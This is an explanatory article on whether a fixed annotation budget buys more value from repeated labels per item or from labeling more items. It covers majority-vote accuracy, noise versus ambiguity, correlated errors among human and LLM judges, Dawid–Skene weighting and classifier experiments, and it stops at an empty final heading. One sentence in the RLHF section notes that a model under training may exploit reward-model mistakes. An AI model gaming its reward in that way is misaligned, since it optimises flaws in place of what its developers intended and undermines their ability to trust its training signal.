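# Repeated labeling versus labeling more items under a fixed budget

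## What is the choice between more judgments and more items?

Many machine-learning systems depend on human judgments. People decide whether a comment is offensive, whether a scan shows disease, or which of two chatbot answers is better, and developers use these decisions to train or evaluate a model. One person's answer is an unreliable guide to the truth or to what people in general think, because people make mistakes and also disagree for good reasons. Asking several people about the same item can make the result more reliable, but each repeated judgment uses money that could have bought a judgment on a new item.

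The question became pressing when online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it cheap to hire non-specialists for very small tasks. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) describes a data buyer who can either collect several cheap labels on the data she already has or pay more for new data points. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A reviewer could ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 opinions, but the first gives a broad sense of the restaurant, while the second gives much more information about particular dishes.

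### A budget of 12,000 judgments

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared several ways of using 12,000 judgments to train language models on tasks such as spotting offensive statements. One plan used a single judgment on each of 12,000 examples, and another used three on each of 4,000. In a third, they collected one judgment on each of 10,000 examples, trained a first model on them, and used that model to pick out the 1,000 labels most likely to be wrong. They then used the remaining 2,000 judgments to get two more for each of those examples. The table includes a more extreme plan for comparison.

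| Plan | Items judged | Judgments per item | Items given up, compared with judging each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labeling | 12,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Even repetition | 4,000 | 3 | 8,000 |
| Uneven mix | 10,000 | 1 on 9,000 items, 3 on 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Heavy repetition | 1,200 | 10 | 10,800 |

An *item* is one thing to judge: an image, a sentence, or a prompt with two responses. A *judgment*, or label, is one person's answer on one item, and that person is an *annotator* or rater. The *budget* B is the number of judgments the buyer can afford, and the *redundancy* k is the number of independent judgments on each item. With n items,

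B = n × k.

Single labeling means k = 1, and repeated labeling means k is greater than 1 for at least some items. In the uneven mix, k varies by item, so B is the sum of the individual k's, and the average redundancy is 1.2. The formula counts only judgments, so it treats the items themselves as free. If items also cost money, the same budget allows a different set of plans.

*Label accuracy*, q, is the probability that one judgment is correct, so it only makes sense where a correct answer exists. If q is 0.8, single labeling of 12,000 items yields about 2,400 wrong labels, and the dataset doesn't show which ones are wrong. Usually q is an average. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) averages over both annotators and items, so a q of 0.8 could describe items that are all moderately hard, or many easy items plus some on which annotators do little better than guess. Ipeirotis and colleagues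 use a simpler model, in which an annotator is equally accurate on every item.

The most common way to combine several judgments of an item is a *majority vote*, which keeps the most frequent answer and drops the rest. Ties can't occur when there are two possible answers and k is odd. Chen and colleagues, whose tasks sometimes offered more than two answers, broke ties at random. If annotators err independently and q is above one half, the vote is right more often than a single judgment, by a margin that depends on q and k.

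A vote discards the size of the majority. If six of ten annotators call one comment toxic and all ten call another toxic, both comments get the label "toxic". A *soft label* keeps the share of annotators behind each answer, here 0.6 and 1.0, and a model can be trained on that share or tested against it. The buyer can also skip merging and use each annotator's judgment as a separate training example, as *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes.

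Notation varies between papers. Dorner and Hardt use k for the whole budget and m for the number of judgments on one item. Chen and colleagues use r for redundancy. Ipeirotis and colleagues use p for the accuracy of one annotator and q for the accuracy of the merged label.

### Three uses for the same judgments

The 12,000 judgments might be used to train a classifier, train a reward model, or score finished models on a test set. There is no strong reason to expect the same split between more items and more judgments per item to suit all three uses.

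A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "offensive" and "not offensive". During training it learns patterns that hold across many items, so correct labels on similar comments can offset a wrong label on one. Training therefore averages out some labeling errors even if the buyer pays for no repeat labels. New items also expose the model to phrasings and topics it would otherwise miss. How well the averaging works depends on the learning method and on how many labels are wrong, which is why researchers have run so many experiments on labeling for classifier training.

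Reward models are trained on *preference comparisons*, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. Developers collect comparisons because it is often much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be right or both wrong. Some interfaces let annotators say how much better one response is, or declare a tie, but developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

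A *reward model* turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The standard way to connect the scores to the judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

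If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of winning. If A's score is 1 point higher, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the reward model to score another model's responses, and train that second model to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

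Several features of this use could shift the balance between judgments and items. Preference data have no answer key; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that people make these judgments under particular instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. Items also become outdated. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons between responses from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, so they cannot stockpile items for years. Mistakes in the reward model can do more harm than ordinary prediction errors because, as Liu and colleagues warn, the model under training may learn to exploit them. It isn't clear whether this risk favors spending more on each comparison to get it right or covering more prompts so that fewer kinds of response go unexamined.

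The judgments in a test set are used to score models, so no learner averages out their errors. The best way to allocate judgments depends on what the tester wants to measure. Dorner and Hardt consider a tester who wants to know which of two classifiers is right more often. Wrong labels distort both classifiers' scores, but the tester mainly needs the better one to score higher. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) also consider testers who want to know how closely a model's spread of answers matches the spread among people, which requires more than one judgment per item.

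Habit also influences the choice. Dorner and Hardt observe that dataset builders commonly collect more labels per item for testing than for training because they believe test labels should be accurate. Pandita and colleagues trace the customary three to five labels per test item to research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation, so the convention may have little to do with what a tester needs.

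### Noise and ambiguity

Disagreement among annotators is *noise* when it comes from error, inattention or misunderstanding. It is *ambiguity* when careful annotators still disagree because more than one answer is defensible.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a good way to identify noise in labels. Annotators read pairs of statements, decided whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither, and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In one pair, the first statement says that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second says the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators answered that the first statement makes the second false. One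 of them also entered the opposite answer, with a reason about a speaker who "does not understand" that had nothing to do with the text. On review, all four rejected that answer, including the annotator who had entered it. When every annotator rejects a label, including the one who gave it, it is fairly safe to call it an error.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example of ambiguity from a preference dataset, a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response discusses style and other factors one by one in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how much detail each person likes. Neither choice is a mistake, so asking a fourth or a tenth person would show more precisely how many people like long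 answers, but it wouldn't make either choice the right one.

In most tasks, disagreement comes from both annotator error and real differences in judgment. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often a name occurs in a document is at the objective end, where any disagreement is almost certainly a mistake. Image classification is in the middle, because the picture can be unclear even when the instructions are clear. Deciding whether a remark is sexist is at the subjective end, because it draws on the annotator's own beliefs and experience. Even there, they caution, some of the disagreement is carelessness. The buyer therefore can't tell from a two-to-one vote whether the third annotator misread the question or had a good reason to disagree.

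Whether more judgments help depends on where the disagreement comes from. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources: the item, the annotator and the moment. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is a problem with the item, because the grammar doesn't settle whether the bird or the cage can talk. An annotator who lacks medical knowledge may wrongly reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. A tired annotator may agree that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then deny it on another occasion. More judgments won't resolve the ambiguity in the bird sentence, but adding annotators can average out errors from tiredness, and from gaps in knowledge if most of them don't share the same gap. Asking the same annotator again helps only with tiredness.

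### What repetition buys and what it costs

Repeated labeling can produce cleaner labels through a majority vote, wherever there is a correct answer to recover. It also shows how far annotators agree. If 12,000 items are judged once each, careful and careless annotators can produce datasets that look alike, because no two people answered the same question. A second judgment on even a sample of items lets the buyer calculate an agreement score. Kraus and Kroll recommend measures such as Cohen's kappa, which accounts for agreement expected by chance, rather than a simple percentage.

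High agreement does not guarantee good labels, however. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that sorted television programmes by level of violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. They did agree, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

The third use of repeated labeling is to estimate how opinion spreads over the possible answers, which tends to need more judgments per item. With two possible answers and k = 3, a soft label can take only four values: 0, one third, two thirds and 1. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic. Three annotators picked at random will still agree unanimously 28% of the time, making the comment look uncontroversial. Three judgments may be enough to catch slips, but probably not to measure how divided people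 are.

Repeating judgments under a fixed budget leaves more items unlabeled, which is easy to overlook because those items don't appear in the data. Suppose one comment in a thousand uses a coded insult that a classifier should recognise. With 12,000 judgments, labeling each comment once would yield about twelve examples. Judging each comment three times would cover 4,000 comments and yield about four examples, and judging each ten times would cover 1,200 and yield one or two. On a test set, cutting 12,000 items to 4,000 makes the random error in a model's score about 1.7 times as large if the labels are equally good, so cleaner labels first have to offset that increase.

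Leaving items out matters more when they differ from the ones that remain. If the 8,000 comments that the three-judgment plan leaves out are near copies of the 4,000 it keeps, a model would learn little from them. The uneven mix leaves out only 2,000 items, but it relies on the buyer being able to guess which labels are worth checking again.

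## How much does each extra judgment improve a label?

Take an item with two possible answers and three annotators, each of whom is right with probability q, independently of the others. Their majority vote is right if all three are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to pick the one who is wrong, each with probability q²(1 − q), so the accuracy of the vote is

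$$M_3(q) = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

For any odd number k of annotators, the same sum runs over every way in which more than half of them can be right:

$$M_k(q) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{k-j}.$$

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) bases its analysis of repeated labeling on this formula. The Marquis de Condorcet applied the same reasoning to juries in 1785.

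| One judgment (q) | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Gain from 1 to 3 | Gain from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.096 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.072 | 0.019 |

At q = 0.8, collecting three judgments per item instead of one roughly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%. A buyer with 12,000 judgments could label 4,000 items three times each, with about 416 wrong labels, or 12,000 items once each, with about 2,400 wrong.

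Judgments four and five always add less than judgments two and three did. Another pair can change the result only if the leading answer is ahead by one vote and both new judgments go against it. The lead is always one after a single judgment, but after three it is one only when they split two to one, which happens 63% of the time at q = 0.7 and 27% of the time at q = 0.9. If the first two judgments agree, the third can't change the winner, so a buyer who only wants the winner can stop there. Adding only a second judgment doesn't help if a coin settles ties, because a vote of two is then right with probability q² + q(1 − q) = q, the same as a single judgment.

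### Weak and unequal annotators

At q = 0.5, the vote's accuracy stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of judgments. Below one half, voting makes the label worse. An accuracy of 0.4 falls to 0.352 with three judgments and 0.317 with five. Few buyers would knowingly hire annotators this poor, but accuracy can easily fall below one half on items with a tempting wrong answer. With more than two possible answers, voting can still help below one half if the errors are spread across the wrong answers. If annotators choose the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30% of the time, a vote of three is right about 42% of the time.

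Annotators also differ in skill. Ipeirotis and colleagues consider three annotators with evenly spaced accuracies. If these are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best annotator alone. With a middle accuracy of 0.7, the vote is more accurate than the best annotator only if the other two accuracies are each within about 0.09 of 0.7. But the buyer often doesn't know who the best annotator is.

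In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, an early test on Mechanical Turk, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) measured how many non-experts it takes to match one expert. Ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. On average, the mean rating of four workers agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. A dollar bought worker ratings equivalent to 875 expert ratings.

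The figure of four is not a good general rule. Each expert's ratings correlated only about 0.58 with the average of the other experts, so the standard was not very demanding, and averaging ratings on a scale is different from taking a majority vote. When workers made a yes-or-no judgment about whether one sentence follows from another, a vote of ten was 89.7% accurate, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of items.

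### Items of uneven difficulty

The formula assumes q is the same for every item. When q is only an average, the gain from voting depends on how errors are spread across items.

| How an average accuracy of 0.8 arises | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every item | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 1.0 on half the items, 0.6 on the other half | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| Always right on 80% of items, always wrong on 20% | 0.800 | 0.800 |

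In the second dataset, half the repeat judgments go to items that everyone gets right, and taking three votes raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points instead of 9.6. In the third, everyone gives the same answer to each item, so voting changes nothing.

Above one half, the curve of M_k flattens as q rises, so the vote gains less accuracy on easy items than it loses on hard ones. M_k(q) is therefore an upper limit on the vote's accuracy if annotators err independently on each item and are right at least half the time on every one. If they are right less than half the time on some items, the vote can exceed this limit when average accuracy is low. Suppose annotators are always wrong on a fifth of the items and right 75% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 0.6, and a vote of three reaches 0.675, above the 0.648 in the first table. A vote of three can't exceed the limit once average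 accuracy is 0.75 or higher.

A buyer can get some idea of which case applies by checking how often annotators agree on a sample. Two annotators would agree on 68% of items in the first dataset, 76% in the second and 100% in the third. If accuracy is mediocre and agreement is high, more votes are unlikely to help.

### Errors that annotators share

Annotators can also make the same mistakes because they share beliefs or instructions. If the guidelines tell them to mark every comment with a swear word as offensive, they will all mislabel a friendly comment that contains one, and their unanimous vote will look like strong evidence for the wrong label.

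Uneven difficulty and shared beliefs leave the same statistical trace, because in both cases errors pile up on particular items. The correlation between two annotators' errors, ρ, can describe both. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the annotators always err together. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predict the accuracy of a vote by letting q vary from item to item along a beta distribution, which is wider when ρ is higher. For three votes, their model simplifies to

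$$q + q(1-q)(2q-1)\cdot\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}.$$

The last factor is the fraction of the gain from independent judgments that remains when the judgments are correlated. At a correlation of 0.25, 45% of the gain remains, so at q = 0.8 a majority vote of three has an accuracy of 0.843 instead of 0.896.

This matters most for AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human annotators, because their judgments are cheap enough to buy many per item. Yang and colleagues asked the same model for its verdict several times, with some randomness in its answers, on a benchmark of 419 response pairs. Error correlations between repeated verdicts were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs. Across the models tested on this benchmark,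 the independence formula's predictions differed from measured accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and the corrected formula's by 0.8.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify pairs of sentences for which 100 people had already given answers, and counted the majority human answer as correct. On the main dataset the mean error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

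$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Because the judges' errors are correlated, nine judges are worth only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

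Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. On a set of preference comparisons, it had 2.0 effective votes and was 92.7% accurate, while its best member was 95.5% accurate.

Larger panels don't seem to solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models gave 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same three kinds of language task that Kohli used, and 1.7 when judging whether comments were toxic. On the language tasks, the panel reproduced the spread of human answers as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

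The evidence that choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors is weak. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained small classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 across families, yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This happens because joint errors also depend on how often each model errs. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% if their errors were independent, 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% at 0.36. Cutting each judge's error rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower the last figure to 6.8%, so choosing a more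 accurate judge can help more than choosing a less closely related one.

More accurate models may be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A vote helps more when errors are spread across the wrong options, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

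The table applies the three-vote factor to these measurements. The human correlations follow from Kohli's estimate that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

| Who votes | Source | Error correlation | Share of the three-vote gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | Kohli | 0.08–0.16 | about 60–80% |
| Different AI models | Kohli | 0.33–0.44 | about 20–35% |
| One MiniMax model, repeatedly | Yang and colleagues | 0.66–0.71 | about 5–7% |
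| One Qwen3 model, repeatedly | Yang and colleagues | 0.94–0.97 | under 1% |

These shares are rough because the model assumes equally accurate voters. The comparison also favors people, because it treats the majority human answer as correct, so a misconception held by most people never counts as an error. But a gap also appears in forecasting, where answers can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

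### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method was intended for patient records but has become a standard way to combine crowd labels.

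1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, usually from the vote shares.
2. Compare each annotator's judgments with the provisional answers, and fill in a table of how often she gives each answer when each answer is true. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each answer on each item. Multiply how common the answer is by the probability that each annotator would respond as she did if it were true, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
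4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method has estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for three annotators, and the two answers are equally common. The first annotator labels a comment "toxic" and the other two label it "not toxic". These judgments have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the comment is toxic and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it isn't, so the probability that it is toxic is 0.8, and the first annotator overrules the majority. In the next round, the method counts her judgment as 0.8 of a correct answer and each of the others as 0.2.

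With these three annotators, weighting raises accuracy from 79.2% to 90%, but it takes such large differences in skill for weighting to matter. Each vote has weight ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the annotator's accuracy, so with three annotators the result changes only if the best one outweighs the other two together. At accuracies of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75, the best annotator doesn't, and the weighted vote always agrees with the majority vote. The two methods can differ more easily with five annotators, since two at 0.9 can outvote three at 0.7.

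The weights are also hard to estimate when each person does little work. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) tested aggregation methods on 19 crowdsourced datasets. In one dataset, 461 workers gave fewer than four judgments each on average, but a Dawid–Skene error table for its five possible answers has 20 free numbers per worker. Methods that use such tables had lower mean accuracy across the datasets than majority vote. The paper concludes that more elaborate methods beat simple ones only when there are three or fewer labels per item or when many workers are unreliable. Weighting may therefore be worth trying with three labels per item from a mixed pool of workers, but it probably adds little with five labels from a well-screened pool.

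Workers' votes are easier to weight when the correct answers to some items are known. Snow and colleagues estimated workers' error rates from items that experts had labeled and used them to weight the votes. Compared with majority vote, this raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on putting events in order, averaged over two to ten workers per item. Their workers ranged from very accurate to little better than guessing.

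Weighting helps much less when annotators share errors. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed, so it treats agreement on a mistake as evidence that the annotators who made it are reliable. On Kohli's main dataset, the model lowered the AI panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weights based on the judges' known accuracy raised it only to 72.2%.

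## Does repeated labeling train a better classifier?

Three votes per item give cleaner labels than one, but on a fixed budget the classifier then learns from a third as many items. In experiments with real annotators' labels, classifiers trained on single labels usually scored either about one or two points higher than those trained on repeated labels or the same. Repeated labeling did better mainly in simulations with very noisy labels and a type of classifier that easily overfits to wrong labels.

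### Simulated errors and decision trees

In 2008, Sheng and colleagues compared the two plans on 12 datasets with two classes each, such as spam and legitimate email. They hid the correct labels and simulated the annotators' judgments, each of which was correct with probability q. The classifiers were decision trees, which sort items through a series of tests on their features. The researchers checked each tree against the correct labels of the 30% of items they had held back, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

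A plot for a dataset of mushrooms shows accuracy against the number of training items, with a separate curve for each level of label quality, q. Labeling a new item means moving right along the current curve, while repeating judgments on old items means moving up towards a curve for cleaner labels. Repeated labeling should therefore improve accuracy more than labeling new items once the current curve has flattened, if the curves for cleaner labels are well above it.

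On the mushroom data, with items free of charge, repeated labeling sometimes trained a better classifier and sometimes a worse one. In each comparison, one buyer kept adding judgments to a fixed set of items, and the other bought one judgment on each new item. Repeated labeling did better at q = 0.6 with a fixed set of 100 items. By 5,100 judgments, each of the 100 items had 51 votes, which made about 93% of the labels correct, while the other buyer had 5,100 items with 40% of them mislabeled. Single labeling did better at q = 0.8 with a fixed set of 50 items. Practically all of the 50 labels became correct, so more votes could not improve them, and 50 mushrooms were too few to learn from.

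In an extended version of their study, Ipeirotis and colleagues tested a more realistic plan than putting 51 votes on one mushroom. They kept adding new items and collected ten judgments on each. They scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a random positive item above a random negative one, averaged over 50 splits. At q = 0.6, ten judgments per item still did much better than one, even when items were free. Single labeling also ran out of mushrooms, because the training pool held only about 5,700.

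Repeated labeling looked even better when items cost money. In one test, Sheng and colleagues set the price of an item at three times the price of a judgment. An item with one judgment then costs 4 units and an item with five costs 8, so collecting five judgments per item halves the number of items the budget can buy, whereas it would cut the number to a fifth if items were free. At q = 0.6, five judgments per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Ipeirotis and colleagues found the same advantage when an item cost ten times as much as a judgment and each item received twelve judgments, which again halves the number of items. The advantage grew with the price of an item, including at q = 0.8.

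However, an accuracy of 0.6 is very low for a two-way choice. Two such annotators would agree on only 52% of items, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Sheng and colleagues defended this noise level by citing a survey in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. But if the diagnoses had two possible answers and the experts erred independently, 65% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.77. Repeated labeling therefore has its clearest advantage under conditions that many buyers could avoid by screening annotators or improving instructions.

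### Real annotators and word senses

Text from the web is nearly free, so language research is a good test of whether repeated labeling is worthwhile when items are this cheap. *To Annotate More Accurately or to Annotate More* (Dligach, Nielsen and Palmer, 2010) used data from OntoNotes, a large project that labeled the meanings of words in context. Two annotators had independently chosen the sense of each verb, and a third, more experienced annotator had settled their disagreements. The experiment covered 66,228 uses of 215 verbs with an average of 4.7 senses each.

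Realistic prices for each plan come from the project's accounts. One judgment cost 8.33 cents, and settling a disagreement cost another 10 cents. With two judgments per item and disagreements on 14% of items, a double-checked label cost about 18 cents on average, as much as 2.17 single labels. Dligach and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each verb, a support vector machine that separates the verb's senses with linear boundaries, and tested it on double-checked labels.

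When the budget was just large enough to label every training item once, single labeling averaged 82.99% accuracy, against 81.13% for double-checking fewer items. Single labeling reached 81.13% with about 60% of that budget, and its average accuracy was higher at every budget tested.

Their figures also show the separate effects of cleaner labels and more items. With the same number of items, accuracy was 80.21% with single labels and 81.13% with double-checked labels, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Labeling 2.17 times as many items once each raised accuracy from 80.21% to 82.99%, a gain of 2.8 points, or about three times the gain from double-checking.

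Dligach and colleagues also tested a 2009 proposal by Beigman and Klebanov that buyers collect at least two judgments per item and discard items on which annotators disagree. Beigman and Klebanov argued that annotators may consistently favor one answer on hard items, which could shift the classifier's boundary so far that it gets easy items wrong. Dligach and colleagues replied that easy items seldom lie closer to the boundary than hard ones. Discarding items with disagreements gave 80.78% accuracy, the lowest of the three plans.

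The first annotator's label matched the final one 93% of the time, so these data had few errors to correct. That figure probably overstates accuracy, because the third annotator looked only at disagreements, and any mistake the first two shared stayed in both the training and the test labels. Double annotation had also improved the single labels in this experiment, because OntoNotes used agreement rates to rewrite confusing sense definitions and to remove annotators with consistently low agreement. A project that collected only single labels would not have had this check, and its labels might have been worse.

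### Classifiers that memorize mistakes

Decision trees and linear classifiers respond differently to wrong labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, explain this with the example of learning to identify senior citizens by age, where the correct rule is anyone over 65. A linear classifier can only pick one cutoff, which will probably land near 65 even if many labels are wrong, and seeing more people close to that age will help it. A decision tree that can divide the age range into any number of bands can fit a small band around each mislabeled person and then repeat the annotators' mistakes on new people of the same age.

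A simulation study compared single and repeated labeling on artificial data with two classes and 50 features, using a budget of 500 judgments and simulated annotators who were right 75% of the time. The repeated-labeling plans allowed up to three, five or seven votes per item but stopped once one answer had a majority of the planned votes. The three-vote plan used 2.4 judgments per item on average and so covered about 210 items. Single labeling was best for two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. Decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and nearest-neighbor classifiers (which copy the labels of similar items) did better with repetition. Repetition helped deeper trees more. Logistic regression also gained more from repetition as the number of features grew, because extra features make it easier for even a linear classifier to fit wrong labels.

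Larger budgets favored single labeling. For trees and annotators who were 75% accurate, repeated labeling trained better classifiers until the budget reached about 60,000 judgments. By then, there were enough items for training to average out much of the label noise.

When annotators had an accuracy of only 0.55, single labeling overtook repeated labeling sooner, at about 4,000 judgments. Voting does little for annotators this weak. Three votes raise label accuracy from 0.55 to 0.575, compared with a rise from 0.75 to 0.844 for the better annotators. Excellent annotators made so few errors that single labeling was always better. In a further test with trees and a budget of 500, repetition helped most when annotators were right about 65% to 75% of the time.

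Lin and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets, still with simulated errors. At a labeler accuracy of 0.55, repeated labeling did better on the five datasets with 100 or more features and worse on the other seven. With decision trees, repeated labeling was nearly always better, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. A buyer whose classifier benefits greatly from repeated labels might therefore do better to change the classifier first. This result also weakens the case for repeated labeling from the 2008 experiments, whose main comparisons of one judgment with several used only decision trees.

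### Fine-tuning language models on 12,000 judgments

By 2021, researchers usually built text classifiers by fine-tuning, or taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labeled examples. In the experiment with 12,000 judgments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa (82 million parameters) and DeBERTa-XLarge (750 million). DeBERTa-XLarge was among the strongest models of its day on many language tasks, though it is small by current standards. They also trained a much simpler classifier with FastText, a method that ignores word order.

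The tasks were spotting offensive statements, deciding how one sentence bears on the truth of another, sorting reviews by sentiment, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. Each dataset had several real judgments per item, so the researchers could simulate single labeling by drawing one at random. The table gives DeBERTa-XLarge's scores. The last column gives its scores when trained on merged labels for all 12,000 items, which would take at least three times the budget.

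| Task | 12,000 items, one judgment each | 4,000 items, three judgments each | 12,000 items, merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive statements | 86.0 | 84.5 | 86.2 |
| Sentence pairs | 87.4 | 86.1 | 88.3 |
| Sentiment | 72.7 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| News questions | 50.3 | 47.9 | 52.3 |

Single labeling beat three votes in all 11 combinations of model and task, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. (FastText could not do the news questions.) Some of these gaps are small compared with the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on news questions. The consistency across all 11 comparisons is better evidence than any one gap, although the comparisons are not independent because they share data.

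As with the word senses, adding items helped more than cleaning the labels. Across the 11 combinations, replacing single labels with merged labels on the same 12,000 items added 0.1 to 2.0 points. Increasing the number of items from 4,000 to 12,000, with similarly clean labels, added 1.4 to 4.4 points.

### Checking only the suspicious labels

Chen and colleagues did find repeated judgments useful in the uneven plan, which rechecks the 1,000 most suspicious of 10,000 single labels. They compared four ways of finding those labels. The best overall was to train a model until it stopped improving on separate data, stopping before it could memorize wrong labels, and then pick the items whose labels fitted its predictions worst. This method found sentences such as "I went on June 4th around 10:30", which an annotator had labeled as expressing mixed feelings.

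Averaged over the models, this plan beat single labeling by 0.1 points on offensive statements, 0.4 on sentence pairs, 0.7 on sentiment and 0.6 on news questions. These gains are small, but the plan trained on 2,000 fewer items. With DistilRoBERTa on the sentiment task, 57% of the labels the plan picked for checking were wrong. Another method picked labels to which the model gave a low probability throughout training. Only 19% of those labels were wrong, and the resulting classifier did worse than one trained on single labels.

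When the researchers picked the 1,000 items at random, DistilRoBERTa scored lower than with single labeling on all four tasks. The extra judgments were worth buying only if the buyer could direct them to mislabeled items. In a later check on the sentiment task, labeling 8,000 items and rechecking 2,000 of them worked better than the original split, but a buyer would not have known this in advance.

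One training method compensates for noisy labels without repeated judgments. It adds a layer to the model that learns how often annotators confuse one class with another, then removes the layer after training. With 12,000 single labels, the method improved average scores by 0.3 points on offensive statements and 0.5 on sentence pairs, slightly more than rechecking did, but lowered the sentiment score by 0.2. It also couldn't handle the news questions, where the answer is a stretch of text rather than one of a few classes.

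### Boxes on X-rays and old documents

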